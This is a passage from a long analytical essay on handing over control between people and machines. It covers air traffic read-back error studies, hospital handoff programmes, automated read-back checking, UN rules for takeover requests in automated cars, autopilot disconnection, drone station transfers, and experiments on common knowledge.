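Cardosi sampled 47 hours of tape, about half of it from busy periods, from eight US centres that control aircraft between airports. One former controller and three pilots reviewed 3,576 clearances, which here include all instructions to manoeuvre or change frequency. They found 27 read-back errors, three of which controllers failed to correct. In *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (2017), Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten hours of recordings from June 2016 and found nearly the same error rate.

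| Recordings | Sample | Read-back errors | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, eight centres (Cardosi) | 47 hours, 3,576 clearances | 27 (0.76%) | 3 (11%) |
| En route, Kansas City (Lennertz and colleagues) | 10 hours, 1,169 clearances | 9 (0.77%) | 2 (22%) |
| Approach control, early 1990s (Morrow and colleagues, cited by Cardosi) | 42 hours | under 1% | about half |
| Airport towers, 1990s (Cardosi's studies, cited by Chen and colleagues) | not given | 1% or less | 40% |
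| Approach control, a later study (cited by Chen and colleagues) | not given | 6% | 92% |

On an en route frequency, a controller's silence after a read-back is good evidence that the read-back was correct. In Cardosi's sample, roughly one read-back in 110 contained an error, but among read-backs the controller did not correct, only roughly one in 1,000 did.

The share of errors that controllers miss is much less certain than the error rate. Two misses among nine errors give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 60 percent. Even so, controllers seem to miss a larger share near airports. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues report in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* that controllers catch 90 percent of errors en route, 63 percent in towers and 50 percent on approach. They suggest that controllers catch a smaller share as the number of transmissions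 rises, which would make hear-back weakest when traffic is heaviest.

The figures in the last row of the table are very different from those in the other rows. Chen and colleagues say that differences in method may explain this, and an exchange they recorded at New York's Kennedy airport shows how. A controller told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway, and the pilot's read-back left out the turn. The controller did not object, perhaps because the route allowed no other turn. An analyst who counts every difference between instruction and read-back will find many more errors than one who counts only wrong numbers and directions, and will also find that controllers ignore most of them.

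Errors are more common in longer messages. In Cardosi's sample, the error rate rose from 0.4 percent for clearances with one piece of information to 1.4 percent for those with four. Clearances with five or more pieces made up about 4 percent of the total but produced about a quarter of the errors. She recommends no more than four pieces in a message the pilot isn't expecting. A takeover request is usually unexpected too, so the same advice seems sensible for cars, although she did not study them.

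Pilots may have become more careful since the early studies. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix compared approach-control recordings from 2004 with those used in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996). The share of full read-backs had risen from 60 percent to more than 82 percent.

Controllers at Kansas City had to repeat 5.5 percent of their clearances because the pilot did not respond at once, which is about seven times the rate of read-back errors. A missing reply is easier to repair than a wrong one, because the controller knows that she is still waiting.

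Many of the errors concerned the handover of a flight from one controller to another. When a flight leaves one controller's area, the controller tells the pilot which frequency to use next. The pilot reads it back, changes frequency and checks in with the new controller. Eight of the nine errors at Kansas City, and eleven of Cardosi's 27, were wrong frequencies. If a pilot tunes to a wrong frequency, controllers may be unable to reach the flight until somebody notices the missing check-in.

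A misunderstanding can be heard on tape only if the pilot voices it. If a pilot mishears a heading and answers "roger", or repeats the right altitude and then sets the wrong one, the tape contains no read-back error. Cardosi's analysts listened to one sector for an hour at a time and did not follow flights into the next, so they would usually have missed the consequences of such mistakes. The true rate of misunderstanding must therefore be higher than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

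Chen and colleagues estimate how often an uncorrected read-back error does harm. Extrapolating from a smaller set of cases, they attribute 129 runway incursions over six years to read-back errors. With about 500 towers, two frequencies per tower, one read-back error per hour on each frequency and 40 percent of errors uncorrected, they get one incursion per 163,000 uncorrected errors. Reproducing that figure requires assuming that every frequency produces errors at that rate day and night. Many towers close overnight, so there were probably fewer errors, and each was more likely to cause an incursion than the estimate implies. The estimate also leaves out harms other than runway incursions.

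### Incident reports and their bias

Communication errors appear much more often in incident reports than on the tapes. Kim Cardosi and Alan Yost studied FAA reports on errors and deviations in control towers, 251 of which had enough detail to analyse, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2001). AIN (2008), an aviation news outlet, says that communication errors contributed to 41 percent and read-back errors to 30 percent. These figures are consistent with an error rate of about 1 percent on the tapes, because every report was written after something had gone wrong, while the tapes consist mostly of exchanges in which nothing did.

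Voluntary reports are also biased because people can report only the errors they notice, and they choose which of those to report. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) used such reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Prompt reporting can protect a pilot from a penalty for an unintended violation, so pilots have more reason to report events that the authorities might have discovered anyway. Lennertz and colleagues say that these reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, but are a rich source on its causes. Tapes can show how often errors occur, but they supply few errors to study, with only 27 found in 47 hours of recordings.

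Writers on this subject often drop these qualifications. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in the abstract that read-back anomalies are implicated in about 80 percent of aviation incidents. In the introduction, they give a similar figure for miscommunication in general, as a causal or circumstantial factor. Miscommunication includes far more than faulty read-backs, and a circumstantial factor may not have caused the incident, so the figure does not show how much harm better read-backs could prevent.

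### What a correct read-back leaves open

A correct read-back shows that the pilot heard the words and could repeat them a moment later, but not that the words were right. Lennertz and colleagues summarise an earlier study of reports from Kansas City about aircraft that had lost contact with controllers. Among reports that gave a cause, 22 percent cited a controller's failure to issue a frequency change and 14 percent cited the wrong frequency. A pilot who never received an instruction had nothing to read back, and one who correctly read back a wrong frequency would have confirmed the mistake.

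A correct readback also does not show that the pilot has understood the instruction. On 2 January 2024, an airliner landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport hit a coast guard aircraft that had entered the runway. According to the transcript published by Japan's transport ministry, the controller had told the coast guard crew that they were "number one" and should taxi to a holding point short of the runway. They repeated both parts correctly, so the controller had evidence that they knew what he had said. But Deng and colleagues write that the crew misinterpreted the departure sequence as clearance to enter the runway.

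Finally, a pilot may understand an instruction but fail to carry it out. In some of the lost flights at Kansas City, the pilot misdialled the frequency or forgot to change it. Controllers therefore keep watching the aircraft after a correct read-back, much as the instructor looks at the student's hands.

Sending instructions as text removes some of these problems. A written frequency stays on the screen, so the pilot does not have to remember it. But the controller can still send the wrong message, and the pilot can still misread it. Pressing a button to accept the message is weaker evidence that the pilot has understood it than a read-back.

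### Structured handoffs in hospitals

A receiver who explains a message in her own words gives better evidence of understanding than one who repeats it. The I-PASS programme, which hospital doctors use to hand over patients at the end of a shift, includes a step of this kind. It is named after the initials of its five parts. The doctor handing over covers the first four, which are illness severity, patient summary, action list and situation awareness (plans for what might go wrong). In the fifth, synthesis by receiver, the other doctor summarises what she has heard, asks questions and restates the main tasks.

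*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared 10,740 admissions from before and after nine North American children's hospitals adopted a handoff program. Medical errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable adverse events fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

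The study compared care before and after the change but had no control hospitals, so something else might have caused the improvement. However, the rate of unpreventable adverse events hardly changed, which counts against this explanation, because a general shift in how ill the patients were or in how staff recorded harm should have affected that rate too. The improvement was also uneven across sites, and errors fell significantly at six of the nine.

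Besides the receiver's summary, the hospitals introduced training, a standard written document, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. The result therefore does not show that the summary was responsible for the benefit, which could have come entirely from better information in the written document.

Later studies also found benefits, but with weaker outcome measures. In a 2023 study of 32 hospitals treating adults and children, Starmer and colleagues found that the share of spoken handoffs that included a summary by the receiver rose from 31 to 83 percent, and handoff-related adverse events fell by 47 percent. However, those events were reported by the doctors, who knew their hospital had adopted the programme. Parent and colleagues (2018) randomised the order in which intensive care units adopted a version of I-PASS. Doctors on the following shift were less likely to feel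 unprepared because of a poor handoff, but patients' length of stay and time on a ventilator did not change. I-PASS probably improves what the receiver knows, but the evidence that it improves patient outcomes comes mainly from the 2014 study.

### Automatic checking of read-backs

Since controllers miss some read-back errors, engineers have tried to build software to help catch them. It has to transcribe both speakers, match each read-back to its instruction and determine whether any difference matters. Chen and colleagues asked ten retired controllers what they would want from such a system. The controllers liked having a short delay before any alert, so that a controller who had already noticed the error could correct it undisturbed. They rejected having the software suggest what to say, because they felt it took too much discretion away from the controller.

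The most informative results on real speech come from HAAWAII, a European project that tested its software on Icelandic en route recordings. Helmke and colleagues combined hand-written rules with a machine-learning model and detected 81 percent of the read-back errors. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, reports that 82 percent were detected and that 67 percent of the alarms were false. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funded the project, reports similar results as counts, with 72 of 87 errors detected and 163 false alarms among 2,200 correct read-backs. The machine-learning model alone found only 37 of the errors and raised 133 false alarms, according to the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2023).

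False alarms would make up a larger share in routine use, because only about 1 percent of read-backs in ordinary traffic contain errors, compared with almost 4 percent in that sample. Among 10,000 routine read-backs, about 100 would be wrong. If the software performed as it did on the sample, it would catch about 83 of those errors and raise about 730 false alarms, so nine alarms in ten would be false. En route controllers would have caught most of the 83 errors themselves. If the software and the controller miss errors independently, only about nine of the 800 or so alarms would concern an error that the controller had missed. The delay that the retired controllers favoured would suppress many of the alarms for errors that controllers catch themselves, but it would not reduce the number of false alarms.

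HAAWAII also ran a laboratory trial in which six controllers made deliberate errors. The software detected 80 percent of them, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Errors were probably much more common in the trial than in real traffic, which alone would lower the share of alarms that were false.

Two studies from 2026 use large language models, and both rely on artificial errors. Deng and colleagues altered real read-backs from Chinese air traffic, for example by changing a number or leaving out an item. Their system, which combines a small trained classifier with a language model, sorted 91 percent of 1,140 exchanges correctly into five categories. The classifier alone sorted 87 percent correctly. The language model helped most with wrong read-backs, raising the share the system recognised from 72 to 91 percent.

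*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) asked several language models whether each of 1,000 constructed read-backs was correct. Without examples or extra training, the models were right 71 to 79 percent of the time. This is a poor result, because always answering "wrong" would have scored 70 percent. The best of these models also rated the danger too low in 46 percent of cases. Three small models reached 93 to 95 percent after training on similar examples. The study did not test the strongest commercial models on this task, so the results do not show the limit of what language models can do.

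The models in both studies worked from written text, but real software must first transcribe the pilot's speech from a noisy radio. Helmke and colleagues' rules correctly extracted 71 percent of the Icelandic pilots' commands from automatic transcripts, compared with 88 percent from perfect ones. Neither of the 2026 studies shows how many false alarms a controller would get in an hour of real traffic.

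The models had particular trouble with conditions. Chang and colleagues found that even the trained models tended to treat them as optional detail. For example, "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" shares most of its words with "climb to flight level 350", but a pilot given the first instruction must wait until the aircraft has passed a point called RIVER. In a handover, the condition may specify when control passes.

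## Rules for passing control between machines and operators

A pilot told to climb "after RIVER" has to work out when the condition is met. When one party to a handover is a machine, its designers have to define such conditions in advance, and regulators increasingly prescribe them. Regulations can specify which signals the machine gives, how long it waits and what it accepts as a reply.

The same four questions apply to cars, aircraft and ships: what evidence the machine has that the person has taken control, what evidence the person has that the machine has released it, whether the design risks a control gap or a control overlap, and what happens if nobody responds.

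### The timeline of a transition demand

The most detailed rules are for cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane for long periods without driver input. UNECE hosts the forum where governments agree on vehicle standards. The systems may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version of the regulation limited them to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows 130 km/h.

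The figures below come from the 2023 version, and later supplements have changed some details. One supplement restricts lane changes to roads where the car can handle the speed of approaching vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

While the system is active, it does all the driving. When it needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. The reason may be one known from the start, such as the car's motorway exit, or one the system has just detected, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a fault.

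| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual warning together with a sound, a vibration or both; shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel; suspends non-driving activities on its own displays; keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded, switches on the hazard lights and makes the warning more urgent |
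| At standstill | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lights on and stays put until somebody drives it away |

A minimum risk manoeuvre is an automatic stop in the safest place the car can reach. The car aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and the driver can still take over while it slows down. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. Slower systems may have to stop in their own lane.

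If the event is known in advance, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event without the driver's help. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres, so the demand has to come at least 524 metres before the event if the car does not slow down during those ten seconds.

Unexpected events may leave much less time. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires the sensors to detect things only 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. The car therefore can't depend on the driver to deal with a blocked lane and must be able to stop by itself. The driver has ten seconds to take over, and until she does, the car must handle any hazard. Experiments can test whether ten seconds is long enough.

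Severe failures are an exception. If a critical component fails, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, and UNECE accepts that the car may no longer be able to meet the other requirements. Such a failure may therefore leave the driver with the least time and the least help from the car.

### What the car accepts as a response

The car may not let go merely because ten seconds have passed or the driver has tapped a screen. Apart from special arrangements for severe failures, it may switch the system off only if the driver does one of the following:

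- uses the off control, which must have some protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press, and must work only when the driver is steering or holding the wheel
- steers with enough force, and for long enough, to override the system
- brakes or accelerates enough to override the system while holding the wheel
- takes hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand or minimum risk manoeuvre, while the system confirms that she is attentive

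The system may count the driver as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, if she is looking at the mirrors, or if her head movements are mainly directed towards driving. If she brakes with no hands on the wheel, the car slows down, but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand.

These rules make the receiver take hold before the giver lets go, which protects against a gap when no one is in control. They also use direct evidence that the receiver has taken hold, as a flying instructor does by looking at a student's hands. A button press alone would be more like the student saying "I have control".

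But a driver's hands and eyes do not show what she has understood. Suppose the vibration startles her, and she grabs the wheel and looks up to see what is wrong. The car detects her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road, just as it would if she had decided to take over. It may then stop steering while she still expects it to steer. The regulation requires her grip to be "a response to" the demand, but the car can detect only that she gripped the wheel after the demand.

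After the automation switches off, the car can soften the consequences by continuing to make small steering corrections and gradually reducing them while the driver gets used to steering. It must not automatically switch to another mode that keeps steering for her, so that she has fewer modes to confuse.

In an emergency, the regulation also allows the driver and the car to act on the controls at the same time, with the car having priority. If the driver's input is about to cause a collision, the car may weaken or ignore it. If the car is already braking or swerving to avoid something, it may delay switching off automated driving until the danger has passed.

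### How the driver learns that the car has let go

The car's equivalent of the final "You have the flight controls" in the pilots' three-step exchange is much less noticeable. When the system switches off, either the symbol showing that it was active or the instruction to take over must disappear. The car must also make a sound, unless the transition demand already included one. After an audible demand, the disappearance of a symbol and the end of the warnings may be the driver's only signs that she is steering alone.

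She can notice this without looking down, because at least one indicator that the system is active must be near her line of sight to the road. But the car needs no evidence that she has noticed. It detects that she is holding the wheel, and perhaps that she is watching the road, but not that she knows it has given up control. This does little harm if she is already steering, but if she has only grabbed the wheel in surprise, the missing information matters more than what the car has detected.

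The car must also record each activation, demand and deactivation, with the reason for it. The required list of reasons for deactivation covers the off control, the steering wheel and the pedals, but has no separate entry for gripping the wheel while paying attention. The recorded times need only be accurate to within one second, so an investigator could establish the order of events but might miss a half-second gap, and could not tell from the record what the driver believed.

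### Checking that the driver is available

A transition demand is useful only if somebody can answer it, so the car monitors the driver continuously. If she unfastens her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second, the car must issue a demand. It must also detect at least two separate signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, that she has been available within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it gives a distinctive warning, and if she doesn't react within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

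Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after giving both signs. In the slowest case the rules allow, the warning starts 30 seconds later, the transition demand comes at 45 seconds, and the minimum risk manoeuvre begins no earlier than 55 seconds. A car may react sooner, for instance if it detects her closed eyes. The car is still driving during that time, so there is no control gap.

The check shows whether the driver could respond, but she can pass it without paying attention to the road. She may have been watching a film on the car's display, and would then have to work out what is happening around her when the demand to take over comes.

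The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the same forum adopted broader rules for fully automated vehicles in June 2026, and that a forum official expected them to enter into force in January 2027. The rules are not yet binding. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the countries concerned have six months to object, and the regulation will be blocked only if more than a fifth of them do. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security software, describes a similar pattern for systems that rely on a person as a fallback. The system must verify that the person is ready before transferring control, and if nobody responds, the vehicle brings itself to a safer state.

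### Driver assistance without a handover

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate for long periods, but only as assistance. From the driver's seat, they can feel much like automated driving. UNECE explains in the introduction that drivers must permanently monitor the road and the system, and that "the responsibility remains with the driver".

Authority therefore never passes to the car. But the driver and the system can both physically control the steering at any time, so their control normally overlaps. A gap in control arises when the driver has in practice left the steering to the car and the car stops steering.

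The first two questions therefore mean something different here. The rules already put the driver in charge, so the car doesn't wait for her to accept control. It checks for evidence that she is still doing her part. According to *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out*, by the European transport technology organisation ERTICO, the regulation as first adopted required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and the car to monitor whether they were watching the road, with alarms after five seconds. Unlike a transition demand, which gives the driver a new duty, such a warning reminds her of one she already has.

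The hands-on requirement is now weakening. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal to let cars on "highway-like" roads travel at up to 130 km/h without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objects to hands-free assistance, arguing that drivers become less attentive as the systems improve, yet remain fully responsible in law and may have to intervene in a split second.

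The objection has merit, because taking the hands off the wheel leaves the car with less evidence that the driver is paying attention. A camera can detect that she has picked up a phone more easily than it can detect that she is thinking about something else while looking at the road. The change also makes the two kinds of car harder to tell apart. On the same motorway, with her hands in her lap, a driver is allowed to stop watching the road in one car but must keep watching it in the other. The regulation requires manufacturers to help drivers understand the difference, but a driver who switches between cars can still follow the wrong rule.

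For a driver who does not respond, the proposed amendments refer to a "Risk Mitigation Function", which in UN vehicle rules means a function that brings the car to a stop. The result may therefore look much like a minimum risk manoeuvre, even though the driver was responsible throughout.

### When an autopilot disconnects

An aircraft's autopilot can hand over control without waiting for anyone to accept it. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the main rule is section 25.1329 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), which requires a quick-disconnect control for each pilot, within reach on the control wheel. After the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a visual and an audible warning that is timely and distinct from every other cockpit warning (eCFR, the government's online edition). When the automatic engine thrust control disconnects, a lesser alert, called a caution, is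 enough.

When a pilot presses the disconnect button, the press is some evidence that the pilot is taking over, because the button is on the controls. There is no such evidence when the autopilot disconnects by itself. The warning comes after the disconnection, so nobody is flying the aircraft until one of the pilots reacts.

This is the "let go on sending the offer" rule from the example of lost messages. It would be reckless in a car whose driver is watching a film, but an airliner has pilots on duty, and an aircraft in steady flight usually holds its course for a few seconds without control input. An autopilot may also be unable to wait safely for a reply, as on Air France 447, where it would have had to keep flying on unreliable airspeed readings.

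A good warning can show who caused the change. In Garmin's avionics manual page *AFCS Aural Alerts* (2026), the disconnect tone sounds once if the pilot disconnects the autopilot and continuously if it disconnects automatically. The single tone works like a read-back, confirming that the machine has registered the pilot's command, while the continuous tone signals a disconnection the pilot may not know about. The page also notes that, on single-pilot aircraft, a setting that splits the radios removes these alerts from the co-pilot's headset. A second pilot in that seat might then miss a change that the first has heard.

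Pilots also need to know what state the aircraft is in when they take control. An autopilot can hold the nose level while the aircraft gets further out of trim, so that the aircraft pitches up or down as soon as the autopilot disconnects. Guidance compiled by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) recommends alerting the crew to conditions like this, which could demand exceptional skill to handle after a disconnection. The pilots may then be able to prepare while the autopilot is still flying.

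To reduce mode confusion, the rule also requires the aircraft to show the autopilot's current mode, including any automatic change of mode. The position of a selector switch does not meet this requirement, because it shows what a pilot asked for, which may differ from what the autopilot is doing.

### Moving a remotely piloted aircraft between control stations

A remotely piloted aircraft may take off under one control station and continue under another. Here two crews hand over to each other through a machine, which has to obey the right one. Procedures vary by aircraft and operator, but a typical transfer has four steps:

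1. The receiving crew copies the settings of the giving station, such as the throttle position, the autopilot mode and the selected height.
2. The two crews talk, usually by telephone or intercom. They compare the settings and agree on the moment of transfer.
3. The receiving station connects to the aircraft and checks that it is getting up-to-date data.
4. The receiving station takes command, and its crew confirms that the aircraft obeys. The giving crew stays ready to take control back until it hears this.

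Matching the settings matters because the new station's levers take effect as soon as it gains control. If a lever is in the wrong position, even an agreed transfer can shut down the engine. This kind of mismatch led to a drone crash near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006.

By talking, each crew learns what the other intends, but only the aircraft can show which station's commands it is accepting. An aircraft that accepts commands from one station at a time works like the single selector described earlier, so authority cannot overlap, but one that accepts commands from both may receive conflicting ones. If the giving station disconnects before the receiving station has a working link, only the aircraft's own automation can control it until that link is established.

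A lost-link plan covers that gap and any later radio failure. The crew stores the plan in the aircraft before the flight. Under such a plan, the aircraft might fly to a certain point, circle there in case the link returns, and then go to a landing site. Air traffic controllers who know the plan can keep other aircraft out of the way.

### Remotely operated ships

Rules for ships are newer and less specific. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2026. The code is non-mandatory, has applied since 1 July 2026, and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*.

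Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore, as the shipmasters' federation explains in IFSMA's *New international framework to regulate MASS*. Physical control can move between the ship's automation, a crew on board and a remote operations centre without changing who is responsible. However, gCaptain, a shipping news site, lists the master's legal role and the duties of remote operators among the issues still unresolved. Standards for training and watchkeeping at sea do not automatically bind the people in a remote operations centre. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that national authorities "may" consider those standards for remote roles.

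The code is goal-based, meaning it sets out what a ship must achieve and leaves much of the method to designers and the authorities that approve their work, so the answers to the four questions will probably differ from ship to ship. The acceptable length of a gap will differ too. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers about 185 metres in 30 seconds, which may not matter in open water but could be disastrous in a harbour entrance.

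The table compares the designs whose answers are more definite.

| Design | Machine's evidence about the person | Person's evidence about the machine | Main risk | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping | Use of the controls, or a grip on the wheel plus signs of attention | A symbol disappears; sometimes a sound | Gap, if the driver grips the wheel without meaning to take over | The car stops itself |
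| Driver assistance | Gaze, and in some cases hands on the wheel | Displays and the feel of the steering | Gap, if the driver relies on the car too much | Alarms, then a function that stops the car |
| Autopilot that disconnects by itself | None | A light and a distinctive sound | Gap until a pilot reacts | Nobody is flying |
| Transfer between control stations | Commands from the new station | Data from the aircraft | Either, depending on whose commands it accepts | The lost-link plan |

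### Why a plan agreed beforehand works in silence

A lost-link plan can coordinate two parties when no message gets through, because they agreed beforehand what silence would mean, as with the regular "OK" signals described earlier.

Suppose the crew stops transmitting if it receives nothing from the aircraft for 5 seconds, and the aircraft starts its lost-link plan if it receives nothing for 30 seconds. The aircraft then follows that plan until it receives another message from the crew. For simplicity, assume that the clocks run at the same rate, messages arrive either immediately or not at all, and nobody else can send commands.

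The crew then knows that the aircraft is following its plan once it has heard nothing for 35 seconds, whichever messages were lost:

- The crew stopped transmitting 5 seconds into the silence, so nothing can have reached the aircraft since then.
- The aircraft has therefore received nothing for at least 30 seconds, and its own rule has started the plan.

The crew does not need to know whether the link failed in one direction or both. If only the link to the aircraft has failed, the crew still receives data and can watch the aircraft start its plan. If only the link from the aircraft has failed, the crew triggers the plan by sending nothing, which always works because there is no command to get lost on the way.

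This is consistent with Theorem 5, because the plan is what happens when no messages arrive. The designer can make that outcome safe, but it does not complete the handover.

A transition demand relies on the same principle. If the driver has not responded acceptably by the end of the waiting period, the car stops, without having to determine whether the driver is asleep, distracted or unable to hear the alarm. Stopping is safe even if the driver never learns of the demand.

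Changing the plan over a failing link brings back the generals' problem. If the crew sends a new landing site and gets no acknowledgement, the aircraft may be following either plan. The crew should therefore update the plan while the link is still good. If the crew hasn't received confirmation, air traffic controllers have to keep both routes clear.

The plan also has to suit the machine's surroundings. Stopping in lane is reasonable in a traffic jam but dangerous on a fast motorway, which is a good reason to require faster cars to be able to change lanes first. And the machine must still be able to carry out the plan. A car with a severe failure might not be able to, and an autopilot that has disconnected is no longer flying the aircraft, so its only fallback is the pilot it has just warned.

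## Experiments with drivers and operators

When an autopilot disconnects by itself, the outcome depends on how the pilots interpret the warning. Epistemic logic sets an upper limit on what they can know, but only experiments can show how people act on what they know. Psychologists have tested whether people act differently when a fact is common knowledge, and researchers and carmakers have timed and questioned drivers taking over from automated cars.

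### Whether people treat common knowledge as special

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker used a story about a baker and a butcher. The baker can make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger one, but the buns sell only if the butcher makes hot dogs. The butcher has a similar choice, and hot dogs are worth making only when their price is high. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, the researchers ran four experiments on 1,033 people and varied how participants learned that conditions were good.

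In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas gave round figures for the results. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2016 talk in which Pinker gave slightly different figures.

| How the news arrives | What the participant knows | Took the risk (Thomas) | Took the risk (Pinker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A messenger tells only the participant | Conditions are good | about 15% | about 10% |
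| The messenger tells the partner too, and tells the participant so | The partner also knows | about 50%, together with the next row | just under half, together with the next row |
| The messenger also tells the partner that the participant will hear | The partner knows that the participant knows | see above | see above |
| A loudspeaker tells everyone | It is common knowledge | about 85% | about 90% |

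About half of the participants took the risk on a finite depth of knowledge, which the players in Rubinstein's electronic mail game never do. Many more did so when the loudspeaker was used, which supports the hypothesis that people recognise common knowledge as a distinct category.

Even the loudspeaker did not make coordination safe. If 85 percent of people take the risk and partners choose independently, exactly one partner takes it in about 26 percent of pairs ($2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15$). That failure rate is tolerable if the loss is small, such as a tray of unsold buns.

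The effect of the loudspeaker has two other possible explanations. Some participants may have played safe because they were confused, since a message about what the partner knows about what the participant knows is harder to follow than an announcement. A public announcement might also prompt people to cooperate directly, without thinking about what others know.

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, addressed the second explanation by asking about beliefs instead of choices. In one of their stories, Edward and his neighbour Sally see a car crash in each other's presence. In another version, a roommate tells Sally about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know she has heard. Participants rated how sure they were that the characters held various nested beliefs.

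When both characters had seen the event together, the average rating was 87.7 percent for knowledge of the event itself, 76.2 percent for two levels of nesting and 72.5 percent for six. Confidence would probably have fallen much faster if people had worked out each level separately. The result fits Clark and Marshall's idea that people look for a single basis, such as joint presence, that supports every level.

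Some participants also made a mistake that matters for handovers. De Freitas and colleagues asked whether it was justified to attribute beliefs of any depth to the characters. Participants answered yes 63.3 percent of the time for jointly witnessed events, but also 23.3 percent of the time when only one character knew what the other had seen. The operator in the dashboard example, whose machine has no camera, is in Sally's position. If she makes the same mistake, she will think the machine knows that she has seen the light.

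Other experiments have found similar effects of public information on charity, embarrassment and whether bystanders help. An overview, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, concludes that people are highly sensitive to the distinction, but it comes from the same research group and is not an independent replication. *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*, by a separate team (Külpmann and Khantadze, 2016), found that around 76 percent of participants chose the option with the best joint payoff even without common knowledge. It attributed the coordination failures of 9 percent of players to first-order beliefs and those of another 9 percent to higher-order beliefs. The 76 percent does not contradict the earlier 50 percent, because the games differ from the butcher's and baker's, but it shows that people often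 try to coordinate even when they lack common knowledge.

### When nobody points out the difference

The messenger and the loudspeaker made it clear what kind of knowledge the participants had. In a handover, the driver has to work this out herself. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tested whether people can do this in three experiments with 802 participants. The experiments used a game in which the starting position determines how deep the players' knowledge goes, so nobody has to keep track of messages.

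An invented card game works on the same principle. Two players, A and B, receive cards with consecutive numbers between 0 and 10. Each sees only their own card and chooses to *stay* or *switch*. They each gain 1 if both switch and neither card is 0, get nothing if both stay, and lose 20 if they choose differently. Whoever holds 0 stays.

Suppose A has 4 and B has 5. Let $p$ be the fact that neither card is 0. With A's card first, the chain of situations is:

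*4, 5* —A— *4, 3* —B— *2, 3* —A— *2, 1* —B— *0, 1*

It takes four steps to reach a 0, so $E^3 p$ holds and $E^4 p$ fails. Higher cards give more levels, but $p$ is never common knowledge.

A player who holds 1 must stay to avoid all risk of a mismatch, because the other player might hold 0. A player who holds 2 must then stay too, because the other might hold 1, and the same reasoning applies up to 10. Most people would find it absurd to stay with a 9. But if both players switch unless they hold 0, they gain 1 on nine of the ten possible deals and lose 20 on the deal of 0 and 1. If all deals are equally likely, they lose 1.1 on average. Being more cautious does not help. If they switch only with 5 or more, the mismatch moves to the deal of 4 and 5, and they gain on only five deals, so they lose 1.5 on average. They can avoid an average loss only by never switching.

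Bolander and colleagues found that players tried to coordinate on the better outcome even when they had only a few levels of nested knowledge, and earned much less than they could have. In follow-up questions and interviews, players claimed that coordination was guaranteed, which suggests that they had not simply decided to gamble.

The researchers offer two explanations. Players may be unable to tell several levels of nested knowledge from common knowledge, or they may assume that their partner cannot. A player who assumes this about her partner could have a good reason to switch, because she expects her partner to switch anyway.

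That reason is much weaker when the partner is a machine. Two people who both treat a matter as settled will often act together, even if neither has proof. A car acts on its rules and sensor readings, so it may still require a firmer grip on the wheel after the driver has pressed a button, heard a beep and felt that everything was agreed. These experiments paired people with people, so they do not show how often drivers make the same assumption about a car.

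### What takeover times measure

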